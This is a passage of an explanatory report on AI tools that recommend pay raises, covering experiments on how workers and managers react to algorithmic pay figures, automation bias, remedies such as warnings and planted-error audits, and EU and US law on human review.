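| A skilled player who saw the first AI's recommendation | 95 | Human | 26 cents |
| First AI, based on rules about how fast workers progressed | 98 | AI | 18 cents |
| Second AI, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 95 | AI | 11 cents |

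Workers paid by the first AI earned about 40% less than those paid by human managers, but they did not report detectably lower fairness or motivation. Under a human manager, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether their rating matched their own view of their skill. This link was less than half as strong under the first AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in a low rating when it comes from an impersonal system.

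The ratings may also help explain why workers stayed calm. Paying everyone according to how they rated their own skill would have cost about 28 cents a round, about 10 cents more than the first AI paid. Most of that gap came from the 31% of workers who considered themselves advanced, a rating this AI almost never gave. The other workers had less reason to feel cheated, and they could not see what human managers were paying. The first AI also gave the rating that paid nothing only 11% of the time, compared with 23% for human managers.

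The second AI gave that rating 47% of the time. The workers it judged considered their treatment less fair and lost motivation. Dong and colleagues can't say whether the workers were reacting to the larger pay cut or to the way this AI judged them, because the two AIs differed in both.

The researchers describe the first AI's result as a warning about "silent exploitation". The danger is real, but the experiment does not show that the AI's ratings were wrong, because the human managers may have been too generous, as managers often are. The workers were also mostly young men, who played for small sums for about 40 minutes and could not talk to each other.

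### When a person delivers the figure

The group whose human managers saw the AI's recommendations most resembles a normal pay review. Average pay in this group was about a quarter of the way from the average set by human managers alone to the AI's, though this difference could be chance. The workers knew only that their manager was human, and their sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating matched their own view. Workers therefore seem to react less strongly only when they believe an AI made the decision.

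The way a manager announces a raise could affect whether an employee challenges it. Employees may be more likely to argue if the manager says "I've decided on 2%" than if the manager says the system set the figure. A manager who wants to avoid an argument might therefore have a reason to mention the tool, even after changing its recommendation.

In *For me or against me?*, Chao and Choi report a similar pattern in six experiments with 2,794 participants, who imagined workplace disputes with a bonus or promotion at stake. In some scenarios, a colleague had taken credit for the participant's work. When the decision went against them, people thought it was fairer if an AI had made it, and they were less inclined to question or appeal it. When it went in their favour, the source made no difference. According to the paper, people saw the AI as fairer because they saw it as unemotional.

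Disputes like these can lead employees to suspect that a human manager is taking sides, so the advantage of an AI may be smaller for a routine annual raise. Chao and Choi also found that the advantage disappeared when they reminded people that AI often copies human biases. Employees who don't object to an AI's decision may therefore be relying more on their beliefs about AI than on what they know about the decision.

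### Winning the bonus matters most

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) asked 556 Americans to solve a picture puzzle in teams of three. They told each team that a manager would give the best player an extra £0.50, and described the manager as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender. There was no manager, and a random draw picked the winner.

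Winners generally came to see their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, and losers came to see theirs as less so. The winners were drawn at random, so they had no better grounds than the losers for calling the draw fair. Losing lowered the ratings of female AI managers most, and among male participants the differences between types of manager were statistically significant.

A larger follow-up did not reproduce the effect of gender. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,505 people that used only AI managers. Among the 1,157 people who read a short description of the manager, its gender had no detectable effect. The others saw a face instead, and they rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, especially after winning. The first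 study had also shown pictures, so pictures alone can't explain why it found the opposite.

Winning or losing had the largest effect in the written version too. But losers thought the decision was fairer if the description had presented the AI manager as a confident problem-solver rather than a hesitant one, even though it gave no information about how the manager would choose a winner. An employer could likewise make a pay tool's figures more acceptable to employees by praising the tool, without giving them any information that would help them spot a mistake.

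### Feeling like a number

Other researchers have found clearly negative reactions. Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, ran three experiments in which people imagined that either an AI or a human manager was making decisions about them. People felt more like a replaceable part of the organisation and were more inclined to leave when the AI was deciding. The effect was stronger when the imagined company had a collaborative culture.

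CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* describes this research, which had nearly 700 participants. Although the title mentions a pay rise, the experiments were about promotions and performance reviews. Sungwoo Choi, one of the researchers, expects the effect to be much weaker when AI only assists a human decision-maker, which is how a tool that recommends raises is supposed to be used.

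These results don't necessarily contradict Chao and Choi's, because an employee can believe that an AI was impartial and still feel reduced to a number. People may also react more strongly to the idea of an AI manager than to working for one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which online workers showed no significant differences in performance, motivation or perceived fairness between AI and human management, but people surveyed for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

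Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports on a study in which 60% of participants preferred an AI to a person for decisions about redistributing money, but participants found the AI's decisions less fair and less satisfying than a person's.

Consultancies' surveys of trust in algorithms are weak evidence of how employees judge pay that an algorithm helped to set. HRM Asia's *For unbiased performance management, employees prefer ‘bots over bosses’* cites a Gartner survey in which 57% of more than 3,300 employees thought humans were more biased than AI in pay decisions. Korn Ferry's *Should AI Determine Your Pay?* describes a survey in which two-thirds of job candidates were more likely to accept a job at a firm that used AI to decide pay, but only one in three employees trusted AI over their managers to decide it. SHRM reports that almost 60% of respondents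 in a 2020 Gartner study feared that employees would object to AI in pay decisions. Some of these answers may be complaints about managers rather than praise for AI, and none of them shows how people react to a disappointing raise.

### Effort can change when perceived fairness does not

Employees who don't complain may still work differently. Automated bonuses require someone to set the rule before seeing the work. In *The impact of process automation on performance*, Strobel (2025) studied this feature by pairing 254 workers with 254 managers online. Each worker started with 120 points, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give up as "effort". The manager received double that amount. The experimenter paid a bonus of 120 points to workers whose effort reached a threshold set by the manager.

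Workers chose their effort for two situations. They gave up about 62 points if the manager would set the threshold after seeing their effort, but only 51 if the manager had to set it beforehand. It made no clear difference whether the manager or a random draw chose the procedure. More than 80% of workers considered each procedure fair, and they were about equally confident of getting the bonus under both.

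The difference seems to come from a mistaken expectation. Workers expected a threshold fixed in advance to be about 11 points lower, perhaps because they thought managers would allow for its rigidity, but managers set similar thresholds either way. If the threshold is 60, a worker who gives up 51 points ends with 69, while one who gives up 60 gets the bonus and ends with 180. A survey of perceived fairness would not detect this problem. Announcing the threshold would probably solve it.

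Removing the manager's discretion can also increase effort. Hu (2021), in *Trust versus Rewards*, compared bonus pools set by human managers with pools set by an algorithm that imitated managers' decisions. Employees were more productive with the algorithm, even when the reward strategy and the outcomes were the same. Hu's explanation is that managers find it hard to convince employees that they will reward good work. Strobel's experiment differed in that managers still set the rule but had to do it earlier.

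Employees can also change how they work when an AI judges them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. People who knew that ChatGPT would judge their work wrote longer captions than those who expected a human judge (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and spent less time on them. For a given length, their captions were worse, whether humans or an AI graded them. These participants were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, such as ChatGPT itself. An employer that measured only how much people wrote would think that the AI judge had improved performance.

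Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, found that AI-generated feedback made a firm's employees more productive, but telling them it came from an AI reduced their productivity. This reduction was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. The feedback was about performance, not pay, but the findings suggest that an employer may have a financial reason not to tell employees when it uses AI.

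### Who hears the appeal?

In *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, Gescher (2023) asked 797 people, including 253 students, to imagine that their company was allocating promotions, bonuses or training. Each person read about one of four ways to make the decision and rated its fairness from 1 to 5. One set of questions covered whether employees could express their views, influence the decision or appeal it.

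| How the company decides | Overall fairness | Chance to be heard or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2.83 | 1.85 |
| Manager makes a shortlist, AI decides | 2.91 | 2.17 |
| AI makes a shortlist, manager decides | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| AI and manager each assess what they are best at, then combine the results | 3.29 | 2.60 |

The pattern was similar for bonuses, promotions and training. Giving the manager the final decision helped less than giving them a distinct part of the assessment, such as judging personal qualities while the AI assessed measurable results. A manager's signature may therefore reassure employees less than employers expect. Every arrangement scored below the midpoint of the scale for the chance to be heard. About a third of participants misidentified who made the decision when Gescher checked, so the exact differences between arrangements are uncertain.

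Even where employees can appeal, they may have to go to the manager who approved the figure. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, found that they had to take an algorithm's mistakes to their manager, who could look into the circumstances or hold them strictly to the data. In a pay review, a manager who approved a figure without checking it would have to admit this to correct it, and might also have to justify the change to the employer. (Some employees also have legal rights to an explanation or a human review.)

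Workers do sometimes protest. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig workers, describes a strike in Delhi in which delivery workers logged out of their app. They said the company had cut their pay while new workers earned more for the same work. Unlike the Minecraft players, they could compare their pay and act together. Many workers in the study also believed that people, not the app, ultimately decided their pay, which may have made low pay harder to accept.

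Most employees in an ordinary pay review can't make that comparison. An explanation helps them only if it includes facts they can check. For example, an employee who can see that the system counted her as running one team can point out that she runs two. If she hears only that it weighed dozens of factors, she has nothing specific to dispute.

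## What makes people check the figure?

Warning people that a system makes mistakes can get them to look at more of the evidence, but it doesn't reliably improve their decisions. Asking people for their own estimate before they see the figure makes it influence them less, and having them explain a bonus decision reduced one kind of bias in two experiments. Several of these remedies can also make people reject good advice. Researchers have tested them mainly on students, doctors and online workers, so their value in a pay review is partly inferred.

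### Warnings and responsibility

The simplest remedies are to tell managers that the tool can be wrong and to remind them that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested both on a hiring task in *Check the box!* (2023). Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They picked the best five, then did the same for a second job. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who didn't meet an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

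The experiment combined three sets of instructions with two displays. Some participants read only basic instructions. Others also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information. The rest read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Under each set of instructions, some participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

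| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Right choices out of 5, first job | Right choices out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (28 people) | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors (33) | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility (32) | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first job. For the second job, it led them to spend longer on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But the differences in right choices could all be due to chance. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, so a warning might leave a manager more confident without being more accurate. The reminder of responsibility had no measurable effect on checking or choices. People who saw a single score spent less time on the first screen, but checked as much elsewhere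 and chose equally well.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning users about errors, partly because participants who opened more pages tended to choose better. This may only be because careful people do both. However, even the control group got more than four out of five choices right, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit.

Doctors who know that AI makes mistakes can still be misled by them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors who got advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from the errors.

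A warning about the particular case seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

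A pay tool could use the same method to flag doubtful figures. But most of the models in the pay audits described earlier suggested lower pay for women, so three models might agree on an unfair figure and give it a green light. They would also flag some good figures, and managers would spend time checking those or change them needlessly.

### The manager's own estimate first

An employer can hide the recommended figure until the manager has entered their own. Two recent experiments suggest that this weakens the figure's influence. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On a scale from 0 (the estimate equals the anchor) to 1 (it equals the true value), people averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary influenced people's product ratings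 more when they read it before other users' reviews than when they read it afterwards. The users' reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

People who commit to an answer can also hold on to it too firmly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which cadets at the US military academy and members of the public made a judgment, then saw an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *The confidence equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies of credit ratings in which people moved closer to the AI's suggestions with experience and became more accurate, though their first impressions usually still influenced them. *When do individuals believe in themselves* (2025) reports that people relied on AI advice relatively less when it was further from their first estimate.

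This last pattern could protect employees from absurd recommendations, but it also makes large mistakes by managers harder to correct. Suppose a manager enters 2% for an employee and the tool recommends 6% because her salary has fallen far below those of her colleagues. The manager may dismiss the 6% as a glitch, even though it reflects a pay gap the manager should consider.

Giving the tool's figure less weight makes pay fairer only if managers' own figures are fairer than the tool's. Suppose that asking managers for their own estimate first halves the weight they give the tool's advice in the earlier example, from 0.6 to 0.3. The gap between men's and women's pay then falls from 7.6% to 5.8% if the tool's own gap is 10%, but rises from 2.2% to 3.1% if the tool's gap is 1%.

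Managers need extra time to work out a figure of their own, but the employer can then see whether the weight of advice differs between groups of employees.

### Making people stop and think

Asking for an estimate first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a recommendation. Others make people wait for the advice or consider why it might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos and colleagues, 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary ways of explaining an AI's advice, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

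However, people also became less likely to follow correct advice, according to a summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the student-grading experiment, though, giving people more time led them to reject more of the wrong predictions.

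An employer can estimate whether a prompt to check the figure makes raises more accurate overall. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. Without a prompt, managers accept 8 of the wrong figures and 85 of the right ones. With a prompt, they accept 5 wrong figures and 75 right ones, so they catch three more errors but reject ten more good figures. If each wrong figure is off by 3 percentage points and each needless change puts a raise off by half a point, the prompt removes 9 points of error and adds 5. If the wrong figures are off by only 1 point, the prompt removes 3 points of error and still adds 5, making raises less accurate.

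Much of this research uses online workers. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 such studies and warned that participants may care more about their payment than about the decision they are asked to make. Managers have more reason to care about the raises they decide, but they also have other work to do, so it is hard to say whether a prompt would affect them more or less than it affects online workers.

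### Explanations people can check

An explanation helps only if people can use it to find a mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

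If the explanation for a raise is "based on a rating of 3 and responsibility for one team," the manager can check it easily because they know how many teams the employee runs. A paragraph about market trends and retention risk sounds more thorough but would take hours to verify.

An explanation can also show that the system may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested such explanations on parole decisions. Forty-eight Americans without special expertise read profiles based on real criminal records and decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers invented the charts and the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time.

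The charts did not clearly reduce reliance on the AI. Participants agreed with 58.9% of its recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The system's usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100 with the charts.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that decisions became fairer. For each participant, they measured the difference in decision accuracy between Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. This gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts.

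But a gap measured this way shrinks as people make more decisions, even if they become no fairer. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups will, by chance, show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter. Yet the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, so the experiment is not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

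### A range instead of a single figure

There is little evidence that giving managers a range encourages them to think, though it might, because they still have to choose an amount. At the technology firm, the gap in women's raises shrank about as much with a range as with a single figure, but the experiment did not measure whether managers checked either one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, includes showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect.

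*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each applicant's predicted chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but a more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of getting in.

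The officers may have relied on their own judgment because the score was coarse, because they also read essays and recommendation letters, or because the university told them to treat the score as a rough guide. No group saw a more precise prediction, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the score contained useful information, the officers gained little from it.

Recommending a range leaves room for favouritism in pay decisions. If a tool recommends 3–5% for everyone on a team, a manager can give favourites 5% and everyone else 3% without overriding the tool, so the employer would record full compliance.

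### Who has to give reasons?

The most relevant experiment on giving reasons is in *How managerial accountability mitigates a halo effect in managers' ex-post bonus adjustments* (Maske, Sohn and Hirsch, 2021). In it, 160 business students acted as managers and set a bonus for an employee who had either beaten his targets by 20% or missed them by 50%. The students then learned that he had engaged in nepotism, and they could cut his bonus by up to half. Some had to explain in writing why they did or did not cut it, and expected top management to read the explanation.

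The researchers repeated the experiment online with 270 working people, 28% of whom had management responsibilities. This time a formula had already set the bonus at €10,000, whether or not the employee had met his targets.

| Average cut to the bonus | Employee beat or met his targets | Employee missed his targets |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no reasons required | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| Students, reasons required | 37.7% | 41.3% |
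| Working people, no reasons required | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Working people, reasons required | 38.0% | 38.5% |

People who did not have to give reasons were more lenient with the successful employee, although his misconduct was the same. Maske and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves how they are seen in others. Having to give reasons removed most of this difference in leniency for students and nearly all of it for working people.

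In the online version, people started from a formula's figure, and those who had to give reasons moved further from it when the employee had performed well. The experiments did not test automation bias, however, and nobody can say what the right cut was. The responsibility group in the hiring experiment also expected to be asked about their reasoning, but they did not have to write anything while deciding, which may be why the reminder had so little effect.

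Maske and colleagues asked people for reasons whether or not they cut the bonus. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides, as IBM's reportedly does, adds work for managers who disagree with the figure but none for those who approve it without looking.

Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But people have a stronger reason to check a figure when a child's safety is at stake than when it changes someone's salary by one percentage point.

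If managers must give reasons only when they override the figure, they can avoid the writing by accepting it. Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive but takes longer. At an employer with 2,000 employees, five minutes of writing per raise adds up to about 167 hours. If managers override 4% of the figures, explaining only the overrides would take less than 7 hours.

As a compromise, the software could ask for reasons for a random one in ten decisions, after the manager has entered a figure and whether or not it matches the recommendation. This would take about 17 hours in total, and approving a recommended figure would be as likely to create extra work as changing it. Managers would have to know about the sample in advance, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to think about it before they make it. Someone would also have to read the answers, or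 managers will soon write a stock phrase such as "in line with performance" for every employee. Researchers do not seem to have compared these three rules in a pay review.

### Testing managers with planted errors

An employer can also plant errors, as researchers do, to find out how well its managers check figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

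Suppose the employer with 2,000 employees plants errors in 100 of its recommended raises, chosen at random. Half are obvious, such as a raise based on another employee's rating. The others are subtle, such as a raise that is half a point off because the tool missed a change in duties. The employer counts an error as caught if the manager reports it or moves the raise most of the way back to the original figure.

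| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, raise too low | 25 | 22 |
| Obvious, raise too high | 25 | 15 |
| Subtle, raise too low | 25 | 6 |
| Subtle, raise too high | 25 | 1 |

The managers caught 44 of the 100 errors, but only 7 of the 50 subtle ones. They were better at spotting raises that were too low than ones that were too high, perhaps because they wanted more money for their teams. If they changed 4% of the figures with no planted error, only a few of the 44 catches were likely luck.

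The employer has to restore the original figures before anyone is paid, even where managers missed the error. It should also tell managers that the review contains test figures, although this may make them more careful than usual and inflate the result. An employer that doesn't want to plant errors could copy the admissions experiment and show figures from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. This would measure how strongly the figures influence managers, but not whether managers catch mistakes.

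The override rate alone can't replace such a test. Suppose two firms each make 1,000 recommendations, and managers at both override 40 of them.

| | Wrong figures | Wrong figures changed | Right figures changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 | 36 | 4 | 4% |
| Firm B | 200 | 10 | 30 | 4% |

Firms A and B would both report that their managers changed 4% of the figures. Firm A has a good tool and careful managers, who changed 90% of the wrong figures. Managers at Firm B changed 5% of the wrong figures and almost 4% of the right ones, which is little better than picking names at random.

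The direction of overrides matters as well. Suppose managers override the figures for 60 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women. They raise 50 of the men's figures and lower 10, but raise only 20 of the women's and lower 40. The override rate is 6% for both groups, but the changes favour men. Lee and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommended default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

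If managers raise men's recommended figures more often than women's, they may be biased, or the tool may have recommended too little for men. The employer can help settle the question by planting errors. If it lowers the figures of 50 randomly chosen men and 50 randomly chosen women by the same amount, unbiased managers should restore them equally often. Restoring 30 of the men's figures and 20 of the women's would point to favouritism, although with such small groups a difference of that size could occasionally arise by chance.

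## When does the law treat a manager's approval as a real decision?

Employees get extra rights under European data protection law and California's rules on automated decisions if the manager only passed on a computed figure. Equal pay law holds the employer responsible for an unjustified pay difference no matter who or what chose the amount. Several of the newest rules were not yet binding in early December 2026. California's and Colorado's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the EU's duties for AI used in employment begin on 2 December 2027.

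### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the employee explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the employee can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The article covers any kind of automated processing, from a plain formula to a language model.

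A manager's approval doesn't by itself exempt a pay figure from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Routinely applying automated results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An Amsterdam appeals court reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that Uber's dismissals of drivers were automated decisions because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

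The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has also considered whether producing a figure can itself be a decision, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not the factors or their weights, and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is already an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" like this. Otherwise the woman could have got no explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

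The same gap could arise when an employer buys pay recommendations from a vendor and can't explain them. The argument is weaker if the employer built the tool, because it would have both the figure and the method. The judgment also sets no threshold for how closely people must follow a score. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the meaning of "draws strongly", the phrase in the German court's question, is still open.

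The German court's finding about "almost all cases" concerned what happened after a low score, so the equivalent for pay is how often managers raise a low recommendation. IBM reported that fewer than 5% of managers disagreed with its recommendations, but that figure doesn't show how often they raised low ones. A court would also want to know whether managers had their own reasons for the amounts they approved.

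If Article 22 applies, the employee can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and that the explanation must show how the person's data led to the result. An employee could use this to discover that the tool had missed her second team. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The EU's July 2026 changes to its AI rules did not include that proposal.)

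### The AI Act names automation bias, but not until 2027

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to make decisions affecting the terms of people's work or to evaluate their performance. A manager's approval doesn't take a pay tool out of this category. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement is a requirement for compliance and doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

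The European Commission gives the example of a ride-hailing platform whose algorithm adjusts drivers' pay. Humans formally oversee it, but the algorithm alone sets pay and appeals rarely change anything. This system is high-risk. In another example, managers finish their promotion reports and ratings before an AI improves the wording, and the tool is exempt from the high-risk duties because it doesn't influence the outcome. A tool that shows a percentage before the manager has decided would be very unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

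The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It would probably exclude the technology firm's formula for raises, although the formula seems to have changed what managers did.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to show that awareness leads to better checking. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a warning led people to open more pages without clearly improving their choices.

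These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment tools. For private employers, the duties will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that installs a pay tool in mid-2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply with Article 14. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

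### Unequal pay needs a reason

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive covers pay however the employer arrived at it. Employers must base pay on objective, gender-neutral criteria. Employees can ask for the average pay of women and men who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers with at least 100 staff must report their pay gaps, starting in June 2027 for those with 150 or more. An employer must review its pay jointly with workers' representatives if the average pay of women and men in one category of workers differs by at least 5% and it neither justifies the gap nor corrects it within six months.

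Under these rules, an employer could not justify a pay figure by saying that the system recommended it, because the employer has to point to objective factors behind the figure. But a biased tool can take years to set off the 5% trigger. Suppose women and men start on equal pay, and each year the men get a 3% raise and the women get 2%. After five years the women are 4.8% behind, and the gap passes 5% only in the sixth year.

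EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some missed the deadline. The Dutch government, for example, announced in 2025 that it was aiming for January 2027. Where the national law is late, employees of private firms generally can't rely on the directive itself, although the EU treaty's principle of equal pay already binds their employers.

American pay discrimination law also applies whether or not an employer used a tool to set pay. Under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, an employee who shows that someone of the other sex earns more for equal work doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The employer then has to show that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of work, or another factor other than sex. An employer that can't explain what produced the tool's figure will struggle to do this. Past pay is a risky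 explanation because the federal appeals court covering California and other western states ruled in *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020) that it can't justify a difference, though some other appeals courts are more lenient.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, religion and national origin as well as sex. It prohibits intentional discrimination and practices that disadvantage a group without a business need. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases over such practices low priority, but employees can still bring them.

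Whether managers really decide pay can affect whether employees may sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women bring a joint claim over pay and promotions, largely because thousands of local managers had used their own discretion and the women could not point to one common practice. If managers nearly always accept a pay tool's figures, using the tool could count as a common practice. In 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed older job applicants to proceed together against the software company Workday because they were challenging the same recommendation system. An employer can therefore defend against group claims by arguing that its managers decide freely, but it would lose that defence if its records showed automatic approval.

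### How California and Colorado define human review

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which they define as using its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision
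- have the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations explicitly cover salaries, bonuses and other compensation, but only at businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy act. From January 2027, those businesses must tell employees before using such a tool and explain its role on request. Employees can usually opt out, but an employer need not offer an opt-out for a tool it uses only to set pay or assign work, provided the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

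A second set of California rules, in force since October 2025, applies the state's employment discrimination law to computational systems that make decisions or help people make them. These rules cover pay, and employers must keep the data for four years. A manager's careful review can therefore exempt a tool from the privacy regulations, but the discrimination rules still apply.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed in May, replaced it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the earlier one's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care.

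The new law covers tools that "materially influence" decisions, including decisions about pay. A recommendation can do this even if a person makes the final choice, as long as it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. A pay formula that is exempt in a spreadsheet could therefore be covered once the employer builds it into its review software.

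The Colorado General Assembly also wrote one of the clearest descriptions of a real review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and know the main factors behind the output. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". However, an employer owes this review only to someone who asks for it after an adverse outcome, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. The manager who first approves the figure doesn't have to meet the standard.

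Colorado was still working on the detailed rules in late October, when Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to a revised draft. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked for at least a year to comply and for a narrower presumption about when a tool has influenced a decision. The state had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay the law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date for both states.

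### Forty raises in ten minutes

Suppose a manager called Nadia opens a form that lists 40 employees and the raise a tool recommends for each. She could change any figure, but she approves all 40 in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each, without opening any files. One of the employees, Ines, runs two teams. The tool has counted only one and recommends 2%, while a man in the same job who also runs two teams gets 4%.

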